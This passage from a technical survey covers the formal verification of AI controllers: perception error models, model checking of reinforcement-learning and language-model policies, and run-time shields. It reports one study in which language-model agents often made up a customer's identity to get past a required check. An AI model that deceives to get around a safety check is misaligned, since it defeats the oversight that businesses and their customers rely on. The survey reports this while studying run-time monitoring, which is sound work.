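For bright scenarios, the proof holds with ε = 0.01, so the risk over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the proof requires ε = 0.306, so the upper bound on the risk is 84% after only five. The bound isn't tight, so the real risk may be much lower.

#### Left and right turns

The second case study is a simulated model race car from the F1Tenth competition. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's position and direction on a grid from 21 laser distance readings. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straights. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. The model assumes the controller always has the correct segment type.

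From a good start, the risk is 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns and zero over four straights. The risk is 51.4% over a right turn, two straights and a left turn, even though that sequence has only one left turn. The car probably enters that turn in a worse position than it would from a good start. A designer could use these results to approve the car for clockwise tracks only. Watson and colleagues expect the trends to be useful but advise treating the percentages as rough, because the models greatly simplify the real systems.

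### Intervals and a new environment

A probability from a finite sample is an estimate. The 211 errors in 1,972 images give a rate of 0.107, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 12%. With 21 errors in 200 images, the range would be about 7% to 16%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such ranges into the model. Each transition has a probability interval, and the model checker uses the values in these intervals that are worst for the property. The model also over-approximates the system's motion. Each model state is a small box of real states, and the system may move to any box that it could reach from somewhere in the current one.

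In the first case study, a simulated agent starts at (0, 0) and has to come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting walls at x = 12 and y = 12. The agent knows its own position but perceives the target's position with a random error, which shrinks as the agent gets closer. The team divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. PRISM calculated a success probability of at least 0.69 from (0, 0) and at least 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). The agent succeeded every time in four sets of 1,000 simulated runs, so the guarantee was far below the actual success rate.

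The second case study uses the valley-climbing car from the VESPA experiments. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and the car has to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. The team used 1,008 boxes with 100 images each, and PRISM computed a success probability of at least 0.9991 when the car starts at position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07. But 0.07 is the car's top speed, so the car starts only about four steps from the goal, with the difficult part of the task already behind it.

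#### Checking the model against new data

Error rates from one environment may not hold in another. Before deployment, the team therefore collects new data and estimates the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For each box, they start with a uniform belief about the rates and update it with the new counts. They then draw many possible sets of rates from the updated belief and record the fraction that falls inside the intervals. The median of these fractions over all boxes is the result for the whole system.

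For the agent with the target, the result was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed. In ten environments that shifted the perceived target by 2.45 units or more, the result was zero, and the agent's actual success rate was between 3% and 51%. The team excluded smaller shifts because it could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. The experiment shows that the method detects large changes, but not how it handles smaller ones that an engineer might overlook.

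#### What the confidence statements mean

The method produces three figures, each about a different kind of uncertainty:

- 1 − α, for example 95%, is about the sample. If the team repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting models should contain the true error rates.
- 1 − β, for example 0.69, is about a single run. If the model contains the true rates, a run succeeds with at least this probability.
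- 1 − γ, for example 0.7, is about the new environment. It is a degree of belief, given the new data, that the model also contains the new error rates.

The figures mean that there is a 70% chance that at least 69% of runs succeed. Multiplying them to get an expected success rate of 48% would be a mistake, because in the remaining cases the proof gives no bound and the system may still work well. There is also a trade-off between the two figures. A smaller α widens the intervals, so new data fits them more easily, but the model checker can then use worse values, which lowers the guaranteed success rate.

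The published procedure doesn't fully support the first and third statements. It divides the 5% allowance for wrong intervals among the possible estimates in one square, but not among the 576 squares. If each square has a 5% chance of a wrong interval, an average of about 29 will have one. A 95% guarantee for the whole model would need wider intervals, which would lower the guaranteed success rate. The theorem about new environments also requires the rates in every box to lie inside the intervals, whereas the experiments report the median. Peper and colleagues chose the median because boxes with little data would otherwise dominate the result, but it can hide a serious mismatch in up to half of the boxes.

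### Repeated errors, thin data and coarse states

A Markov chain like TaxiNet's draws each perception error independently of the previous one. But consecutive camera images look nearly the same, so glare that causes one wrong estimate will probably cause the next one too. Suppose the airplane is on the centre line and points right, and the position estimate stays "centre". If TaxiNet then classifies the heading as "straight" three times in a row, the airplane leaves the taxiway in the motion model of Păsăreanu and colleagues. The probability of this is 0.377³, or about 5%, if the errors are independent, but up to 38% if the same glare affects all three images. Separate models for bright and dark conditions remove one cause of repeated errors, but a wet patch or a dirty lens can still cause them within a scenario.

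The data also has to represent the images the camera will capture in use. TaxiNet's test set has 4,084 images from the central zone, where the network's position estimate was right 84% of the time, but only 398 from the zone at the far left, where it was right 25% of the time. The estimates of error rates are therefore least certain near the edge of the taxiway, where another mistake can take the airplane off it. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time assurance of physical systems with software, and found that the papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified. Nobody can test an assumption before deployment or monitor it in use unless it is stated precisely.

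Coarse states also hide differences. TaxiNet's "right" covers headings from about 12 to 35 degrees, and the network probably mistakes a heading of 12 degrees for "straight" more often than one of 34. The table contains only the average error rate, which depends on how common each angle was in the test images. Finer states reduce this problem and can change the verification result. When Peper and colleagues shortened the sides of their squares from 1 unit to 0.75, the guaranteed success probability rose from 0.036 to 0.695. With half-unit squares it was 0.9998. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 they report elsewhere for squares of the same size, and they give no starting point for the test that would explain the difference.

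Finer states also need more data. Halving the side of each square would raise the number of estimates from about 115,000 to 461,000.

### Bounding errors instead of counting them

A perception contract avoids error frequencies. For each true state x it gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment considered, the estimate for state x lies in M(x).
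- Correctness: the closed loop meets its requirement whichever permitted estimates it receives.

Suppose the state x has to stay between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of its estimate of x at each step. If the estimate is x + e, where e is the perception error, the next state is x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e. This stays within the range as long as |e| is at most 2 − |x|, so the permitted error is 2 in the middle of the range and 1 at the edges. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern for a car in its lane, where a larger perception error is harmless as long as the car is near the middle and points along the road.

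The contract doesn't require errors to be independent. Even if the worst permitted error occurs at every step, x stays in the range. Tools can prove correctness from the controller and the physics, but engineers can only test conformance because nobody has a formal statement of which images belong to which state.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres away. They fitted the bound so that a chosen share of sampled estimates fell inside it. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the true share is at most ε below the share in the sample, their method needs

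n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples, or about 23,000 when both ε and δ are 0.01. But a high share of conforming estimates doesn't guarantee a whole landing, as with the search robot's sensor readings. Even if 99% of estimates conform and errors are independent, an approach that uses hundreds of estimates will probably include one that doesn't conform, and the proof then doesn't cover that landing.

When a contract fails, an engineer can narrow the conditions instead of changing the network. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, applied this to a similar landing system, using simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. Their algorithm starts with a range of conditions, either light levels and sun angles or light and snow levels. It fits an error bound and tries to prove that the aircraft settles to within 3.6 metres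 of its planned path. If the proof fails, it removes some conditions and tries again. The algorithm gives the engineer a proof and a list of the conditions in which the system may fly.

Imperfect conformance also matters in practice. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used contracts in reverse to find which true states could have produced an estimate. A car's cruise control could then act on the riskiest of those states. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had been unsafe. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contracts did not fully conform.

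The choice between the two approaches depends on the kind of errors the network makes. If its position estimates are always a little wrong, a contract gives the stronger result. If it sometimes misses a pedestrian, any contract it conforms to must permit the estimate "no pedestrian", and the car then fails the correctness condition. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts cannot quantify safety in this case, whereas a perception abstraction still gives a probability of collision. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines elements of both approaches. Its perception component outputs a set of possible states, and the abstraction gives the probability of each set. This requires a much larger table, since TaxiNet's 15 combinations of position and heading form 32,768 possible sets.

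## Models built by querying the AI, including language models

A perception abstraction comes from running the AI on test images and counting its answers. An engineer can describe a whole controller in a similar way, by asking it what it would do in every state it can get into. This requires a physical model with finitely many states, but no access to the AI's weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. The procedure is short:

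1. Start with the initial state.
2. Ask the AI for its action in that state.
3. Look up which states can follow that action in the physical model, and add them with their probabilities.
4. Do the same for every newly added state.
5. When no new states appear, pass the resulting Markov chain to a model checker.

For the heated room with its original policy, the procedure queries the AI twice, once about a cold room and once about a comfortable one. Neither of the actions the AI chooses can make the room hot, so no query about a hot room is needed.

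The chain contains the AI's own decisions, so there is no difference between the chain and the AI to bound, as there would be with a surrogate. The result is exact for the given physical model, as long as the AI gives the same answers in use as it did when queried.

### Reinforcement-learning policies in COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automates this procedure for policies trained by reinforcement learning. While building the chain, the model checker Storm calls the network whenever it needs an action.

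The savings depend on the task. In a taxi task, the full MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy reaches only 252 of them. In another task, where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy reaches a million of about 1.08 million states. But the chain contains only one action per state, which cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had almost three million states, and the check failed.

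COOL-MC can also change what the policy senses. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool then allows any action the policy would choose at any of the three, and computes the best and worst probabilities. The resulting model over-approximates the behavior of a taxi with this gauge.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a medical benchmark derived from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In this model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, depending on the treatment policy. A network with four layers of 512 neurons reached 0.8751. This result is less impressive because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and a shield replaced any suboptimal action during the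 rest of its training.

Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and checked the policy again. The policy depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. Gross suspects that the network learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, which might fail for other patients.

The check could not reveal such a failure because each clinical state represents a cluster of similar patients, and COOL-MC queried the network only about the average patient of each cluster, described by 47 numbers. A real patient with slightly different numbers may get a different treatment. Tools that analyse a network's weights can cover a whole range of inputs at once, whereas a query covers a single input. Gross also points out that the benchmark is not meant to guide medical practice. Two other papers from 2026 use the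 same procedure, one for bridge maintenance and one for stocks of blood platelets.

### A language model as the policy

Because the procedure only asks for actions, the AI can also be a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define the policy as

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

Here, the function I turns the state s into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the model's answer. If the answer contains no valid action, O can return a default action. COOL-MC builds the chain from π as it would for any other policy.

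#### A few steps on the ice

In one of the three tasks, Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling through a hole:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. If it hits the border, it stays where it is. The prompt contains these rules, the agent's position, and a request for the action that gives the best chance of reaching 15.

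Suppose the model outputs RIGHT at position 0. The agent moves right to 1, slips down to 4, or slips up against the border and stays at 0. The tool adds positions 1 and 4 and queries the model for both. If the model outputs RIGHT at 1, the agent may slip down into the hole at 5. If it outputs DOWN at 4, the agent may slip right into the same hole. The probability of falling in within two moves is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The tool continues from positions 2 and 8 until it finds no new positions. At most eleven positions need a query, because the game ends at the other five.

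#### The results

In the second task, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must not lose all its money and stocks. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested five language models and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of each failure:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
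|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n (e4b) | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 0.3 (7B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

On the ice, an agent that picks directions at random falls in with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did barely better than chance. The reinforcement-learning policy did as well as any agent trying to reach the frisbee could. The highest achievable probability of reaching it is 14/17, or about 0.82.

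The prompt asked the agent to reach the frisbee, but Mistral's policy never does, even though its risk of falling into a hole is zero. Its chain has only four states, and under the rules above, the only policy with no risk is to answer UP at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. (At position 1, for example, any other answer can lead to the hole at 5.) The agent then pushes against the top border and slides back and forth along the top row forever. The study reports only the risk of falling in. A second query, for the probability of reaching the frisbee at position 15, would have returned zero and exposed the problem.

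The other zeros need the same caution. A trader that never buys anything cannot go bankrupt. In the taxi task, the reinforcement-learning policy had learned to transport passengers and reaches 252 states. The language models' prompt gives the position of the gas station but doesn't mention passengers, and none of their taxis reached more than 11 states.

These were small open models of their time that could run on one local machine, so their scores don't show how well larger or newer models would do. A later study suggests how much the choice of model matters. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested three open models on seven tasks with questions such as which action is best in a given state, and graded the answers against exact results from a model checker. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-size model passed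 70%, and a model with one billion parameters scored below random guessing. They note that a model can pass the best-action tests and still fail to reach the goal when it controls a whole run.

### Prompt, parser and seed

The verified policy is the whole expression O(f(I(s))), so changing any part of it can change the result. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states, so its perfect score may depend on how the parser handles invalid answers. In the ice task, the prompt gives the position as a single number, and the model has to work out that 9 lies directly below 5. A prompt with rows and columns might produce different actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb say that they did not try to optimise the prompts.

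A language model normally draws each token of its answer at random, so the random seed was fixed to get the same answer every time. A different seed may give a different policy. Suppose the model gives its usual answer with probability 0.95 at each of the eleven positions on the ice, independently. A new seed would then reproduce all eleven answers with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 57%.

An engineer should therefore rebuild the chain after every change to the prompt, the parser, the model or the seed. Build times vary widely. For Frozen Lake, building the chain took half a second with Mistral and more than four hours with DeepSeek-R1, probably because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

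### Sampling, memory and free text

If the deployed AI samples its answers, the chain needs the probability of each action instead of a single action. The averaging formula from the heated room then gives the transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows how large the error can be if an engineer considers only the most likely action. In a game where a climber dodges falling objects, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy's real action probabilities gave 1. The query had no time limit, so a small risk at each step can add up to certainty, as it did with the heater that someone occasionally left on.

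Ollama, the software that ran the five language models, did not provide these probabilities. An engineer who has them can treat text generation as a Markov chain, as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) does. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker et al., 2026) uses a version in which each state is the text so far and each transition adds a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The model divides its score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If "UP" with a score of 2 and "DOWN" with a score of 0 are the only options, "UP" has probability 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. Its probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Adding up the probabilities of all texts that the parser reads as UP would give the probability of that action. This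 is practical for one-word answers but much harder if the model first writes a page of reasoning. An engineer who cannot see the probabilities can ask the same question many times and use intervals, as for perception errors.

Memory causes a bigger problem. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines the state of an agent based on a language model as the whole history of the interaction. An agent on the ice that rereads its past moves may answer differently each time it returns to a position. Each move has up to three outcomes, so there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 moves. At a tenth of a second per question, asking about all of them would take 11 years. Gross recommends adding only the relevant part of the history to the state, but this requires knowing which part is relevant.

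A check that ignores memory can also give the wrong answer about an agent that has it. If an agent with Mistral's policy also had a record of its moves, it might notice after sliding along the top row for a hundred moves that it was making no progress and try DOWN, in which case the proven risk of zero would no longer apply.

When residents make requests in free text, there is no longer a finite list of states, because a request can be phrased in any number of ways. Two requests with the same meaning may lead to different actions. An engineer can fix a list of permitted requests and build a chain for each, but the results apply only to the exact wording on the list.

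### Models of language-model agents in 2026

A typical language-model agent has a memory, samples its answers and takes free text. Researchers therefore mostly use coarser models than the query-built chain.

#### Unrestricted choosers

The simplest model lets the AI do anything its interface allows. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) represents the language model only by its tool calls, the structured requests through which it acts. It assumes nothing about the surrounding software except that the software can intercept every call before the call takes effect. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) replaces the language model with an arbitrary function that returns programs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines the model's outputs, human decisions and clock readings into one sequence that can contain anything.

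This is an over-approximation, so a proof that something never happens holds for every language model, including future ones. Suppose a home agent has tools for lights and heating but none for the front door. If the rest of the system cannot unlock the door either, the door stays locked whatever the language model does. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, if a rule unlocks the door when the hall light comes on, the agent can unlock the door by turning on that light.

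A model that allows the AI to make any choice cannot show that the agent will do anything useful, because the AI may choose to do nothing. It also gives no probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves its theorems for every possible sequence of replies, but it has to assume a known distribution of replies for its probabilistic results.

#### Automata built from plans or traces

Some agents write a plan before they act. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) turns such plans into state graphs and checks them against temporal-logic formulas. *Lean4Agent* (2026) formally models an agent's workflow and its recorded runs.

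A proof about a plan covers only that plan, and only if the agent follows it and the physical system responds as the model predicts. The agent may write a different plan for the same request tomorrow, so someone has to check each new plan. The translation into a formal language can also be wrong, in which case a checker may correctly prove a property of something nobody asked for. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

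An automaton built from recorded runs leaves out anything the agent has not yet done, whereas an unrestricted chooser includes actions the agent might never take. A violation in the recordings really happened, but a proof of safety covers only the recorded behaviour.

#### Markov models estimated from logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) counts how often an agent moves from one state to another. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts define each state: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. In the logs, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of these cases the stove was on after its next step, which gives a probability of about 17%.

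They also avoid giving an outcome zero probability just because it was never observed, a problem that appeared in TaxiNet's confusion matrix. Every physically possible transition gets one extra count. If a state has two possible successors and the agent moved to the same one all ten times, the model assigns them probabilities of 11/12 and 1/12 instead of 1 and 0.

The resulting chain gives an estimate of, for example, how likely the agent is to leave the stove unattended. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task. They calculate that guaranteeing the estimated probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They say the 30 runs test whether the model is useful in practice and do not certify it.

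More runs would not correct a model whose states leave out something important. Suppose the agent, when it leaves the kitchen with the stove on, usually remembers the stove and returns each minute with probability 0.5. In one absence out of 20 it forgets, and returns each minute with probability only 0.1. It then stays away for more than ten minutes in 1.8% of all absences. A chain whose states record only "stove on" and "agent away" averages the two cases and gives 0.5%. Adding the time away to the state, as Wang and colleagues do, helps in this case, but a language model's text history can contain many other things that affect its next action. Wang and colleagues name the assumption that the future depends only on the current state as a main threat to their results.

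### Smart homes run by language models

Homes are a good test for these methods because language models already control real devices there. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built IoTGPT, an agent for Samsung's SmartThings platform. Asked to "make the bedroom ready for sleep", it divides the request into subtasks such as dimming the light, turns them into device commands, and fills in settings from the user's past preferences. The user can review the result before it takes effect. They evaluated the agent through experiments and a study with 15 users, but did not provide any proofs.

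In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested agents for Home Assistant, a widely used open-source system. They chose the hardest category of an existing benchmark, in which a request mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model in the benchmark's original tests had succeeded on 38% of these requests. The new tests used 250 of them, giving a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to compare agents but provides little information about rare accidents. They restricted the agents to one programming interface, but it gives access to automation rules as well as devices. An unrestricted-chooser model of such an agent would have to include the possibility that it creates the rule that unlocks the door.

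*From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to formal verification. It expresses household requirements in temporal logic, for example that the heater and the air conditioning are never on together. A language model plays the resident of a simulated home and operates its devices while a checker looks for violations. The simulation can find violations but cannot prove there are none.

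None of these three studies proves anything about a language model in a closed loop with a physical model of a home. The proofs that let the AI choose any action could apply to a home agent, but they would show only what the surrounding software prevents. Wang and colleagues' chains for household agents are estimates of behavior in simulated tasks. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb's results are exact, but they concern three small tasks, none in a home.

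Building a chain by querying the AI seems feasible for a simplified home. The simulated home of Li and colleagues has seven devices that can be on or off (or open or closed) and three modes: home, away and asleep. If an engineer divides indoor and outdoor temperature into five ranges each, and indoor and outdoor humidity into three each, there are 2⁷ × 3 × 5² × 3² = 86,400 states. At one question a second, querying the AI about every state would take a day. The engineer would also need a physical model of how the rooms respond, and the agent would have to use a fixed prompt and have no memory. IoTGPT would not meet these conditions, because it stores and reuses subtasks and preferences.

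However, part of what IoTGPT does can be checked without a model of the language model. Some requests produce a trigger-action rule, such as "turn on the heater when the bedroom is below 19 degrees". Once the user approves the rule, the platform runs it, so the older methods for handwritten rules apply. Suppose another request produces the rule "turn on the air conditioning when the humidity is above 60%". At 18 degrees and 65% humidity, both devices would run at once, and a model checker can find this conflict before the second rule takes effect. IoTGPT also sends direct commands, which the platform carries out immediately. Checking the installed rules does not cover the language model's choice of those commands.

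## Run-time checks when the model of the AI is missing or wrong

Software placed between the language model and the devices can also check direct commands. Like the guard that limited how often a vent could open, such a shield blocks unsafe actions whatever the AI proposes, so the same check works for a handwritten rule, a neural network or a newer language model. The vent's guard needed only a record of the last nine minutes, but most shields also have to predict what an action could lead to, which requires a model of the physical system.

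### Planning ahead with a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An AI opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second.

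A program can compute a shield for this tank by treating the problem as a game. The controller sets the valve, and the surroundings choose the flows within the stated limits:

1. Start with all states that meet the requirements.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining set.

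If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level might reach 100, so the program removes that state. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, because that can lead to the first. Opening the valve at 94 litres can lead to this second state, so the shield forbids it. The shield permits opening the valve at 93 litres, because the level can then reach only 99. By the same reasoning, the valve may close at 4 litres but not at 3.

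The game has 602 states, and none of them describes the AI. The shield also needs no information about how the water level affects energy use, which the AI has to learn.

A shield can either give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from or correct its choice afterwards. Correction works even with an AI that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) notes that an AI trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that conflicts with it, so the corrections can harm performance more.

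### A shield for the frozen lake

Some systems have no useful action that is completely safe. On the frozen lake from the previous section, a shield that allowed no risk would force the agent to push against the top border forever. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields for MDPs that permit a limited risk. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the AI takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is within a chosen limit. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky one.

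The calculation starts with the lowest achievable risk of falling into a hole from each position. At position 4, the safest action is LEFT. With equal probability, the agent then bumps into the border and stays at 4, slips up to 0, or slips down to 8, so

V₄ = (V₄ + V₀ + V₈)/3

where V is the lowest risk from each position. Solving one such equation per position gives:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
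| 0: 0% | 1: 0% | 2: 0% | 3: 0% |
| 4: 3.6% | 5: hole | 6: 39.3% | 7: hole |
| 8: 7.1% | 9: 10.7% | 10: 17.9% | 11: hole |
| 12: hole | 13: 7.1% | 14: 3.6% | 15: frisbee |

The risk of an action is the average of these figures over its three possible results. DOWN at position 0 can lead to position 4, 0 or 1, so its risk is (3.6% + 0 + 0)/3, or about 1.2%. With a limit of 5%, the shield allows all four actions at position 0 but only UP in the rest of the top row. At position 4 it allows only LEFT, since every other action has a risk of at least 34%. At positions 6, 8, 9, 10 and 13, no action is within the limit, so the shield falls back on the least risky one.

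### Small risks that add up

An AI that always chooses DOWN at position 0 obeys this shield at every step, but it falls into a hole with probability 3/17 (17.6%), more than three times the limit. Each calculation assumed that the AI would behave as safely as possible afterwards and stay in the top row once it got back there. Instead, the AI keeps returning to position 0 and takes the 1.2% risk about 15 times on average.

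*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general weakness of the usual probabilistic shields. These shields evaluate each action separately, so they do not guarantee a limit on the total risk.

A shield with a memory can do better. On the ice, it could let the agent choose DOWN at position 0 at most four times and then allow only UP. The total risk is then at most 4 × 1.2%, or 4.8%. An agent that uses all four attempts falls in 4.3% of games, reaches the frisbee in 20%, and stays in the top row forever in the other 76%. Without the limit on attempts, it would reach the frisbee in 82% of games.

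Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and avoid interfering with every AI that already meets the limit. Their proof uses a small example in which a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly causes an accident, and the permitted risk is 50%. A robot that chooses the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a robot that chooses it in both always has an accident. When a robot chooses the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. To guarantee the limit, the shield has to block the action in at least one room, so it will sometimes interfere with a robot that chooses the action only in that room and therefore already meets the limit.

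The shield here lacks a model of the AI. A verifier who knew the robot's policy for both rooms could approve it without a shield. The problem doesn't arise for requirements that allow no risk, such as those for the water tank, and a shield can then be both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do guarantee a limit on total risk and become more permissive as they process more recorded behaviour, but these can need many records.

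### Switching to a backup controller

A complete table of safe actions may be too large to compute. A designer can instead verify one simple backup controller and have the system switch to it early enough to stay safe. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The AI stays in control as long as the backup could still keep the system safe after any action the AI might take next.

A delivery robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second, and its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Braking from this speed takes 0.5 metres. But if the software checks the robot only every half second, it cannot wait until the wall is 0.5 metres away, because the AI might accelerate until the next check. If the AI accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, the robot would travel 0.625 metres and reach 1.5 metres per second by the next check, and it would then need another 1.125 metres to stop.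 The software therefore has to switch to the backup controller whenever the wall is 1.75 metres away or less.

The proof uses the limits of the motor and the brakes and nothing about the AI. This can make the shield too cautious. It may stop a robot that was about to turn away from the wall, when a shield that checked every possible manoeuvre would have let the robot continue.

### What these guarantees depend on

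The physical model has to include everything the equipment can do. If 2.5 litres a second can flow into the tank instead of the modelled 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 100.5. Pranger and Könighofer say that building the model can take considerable effort and expertise. Their software leaves this to the user except in a set of ready-made grid worlds.

The shield also relies on sensor readings. If the level sensor can read up to 2 litres too low, the designer can forbid opening the valve when the sensor reads above 91 litres instead of 93. This works because the error has a known bound. For a camera that sometimes misses a pedestrian entirely, the designer needs a perception abstraction, and the result is a probability instead of a guarantee.

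A safe action must always be available. A heater can usually switch off, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. When every option is dangerous, even the least risky action may be very risky, as at position 6 on the ice, where it carries a 39% risk.

Finally, the check has to finish before the action takes effect. Pranger and Könighofer compute all risks in advance and store them, so the shield only has to look up a number. But the table grows with the number of states, and a quadrotor with 12 variables of ten values each would need a trillion rows. A fast check also doesn't help if the property concerns something outside the model. A shield can quickly check whether a command would run the heater and the air conditioning together, but not whether a message the agent sends will frighten an elderly resident.

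### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Like the vent's guard, a shield cannot guarantee that the task gets done, even when all these conditions hold. If the limit for the frozen lake is 1%, the shield allows only UP at position 0, and the agent never reaches the frisbee.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) measured a similar effect in agents based on two fairly small language models. The agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. Software blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both successfully and safely. Blocking individual actions did not give the agents a legitimate way to finish, and they often made up a customer's identity to get past a required check.

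Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain. They also describe Agent-C, a system with the opposite result. When a language model is about to make a forbidden request, Agent-C has it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The difference probably depends on whether a useful permitted action exists when the system intervenes. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in language-model agents, but its guarantees so far cover single steps or short periods, not whole tasks.

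### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose a similar structure for AI systems in general. Seshia, Russell and Wing are among the co-authors. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

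A shield for the water tank is a small example of this approach. The flow limits are the world model, "never overflow or run dry" is part of the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier. The dispute is about how far the approach extends beyond such cases.

Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that designers of autonomous systems in general cannot model unknown aspects of a system's surroundings.

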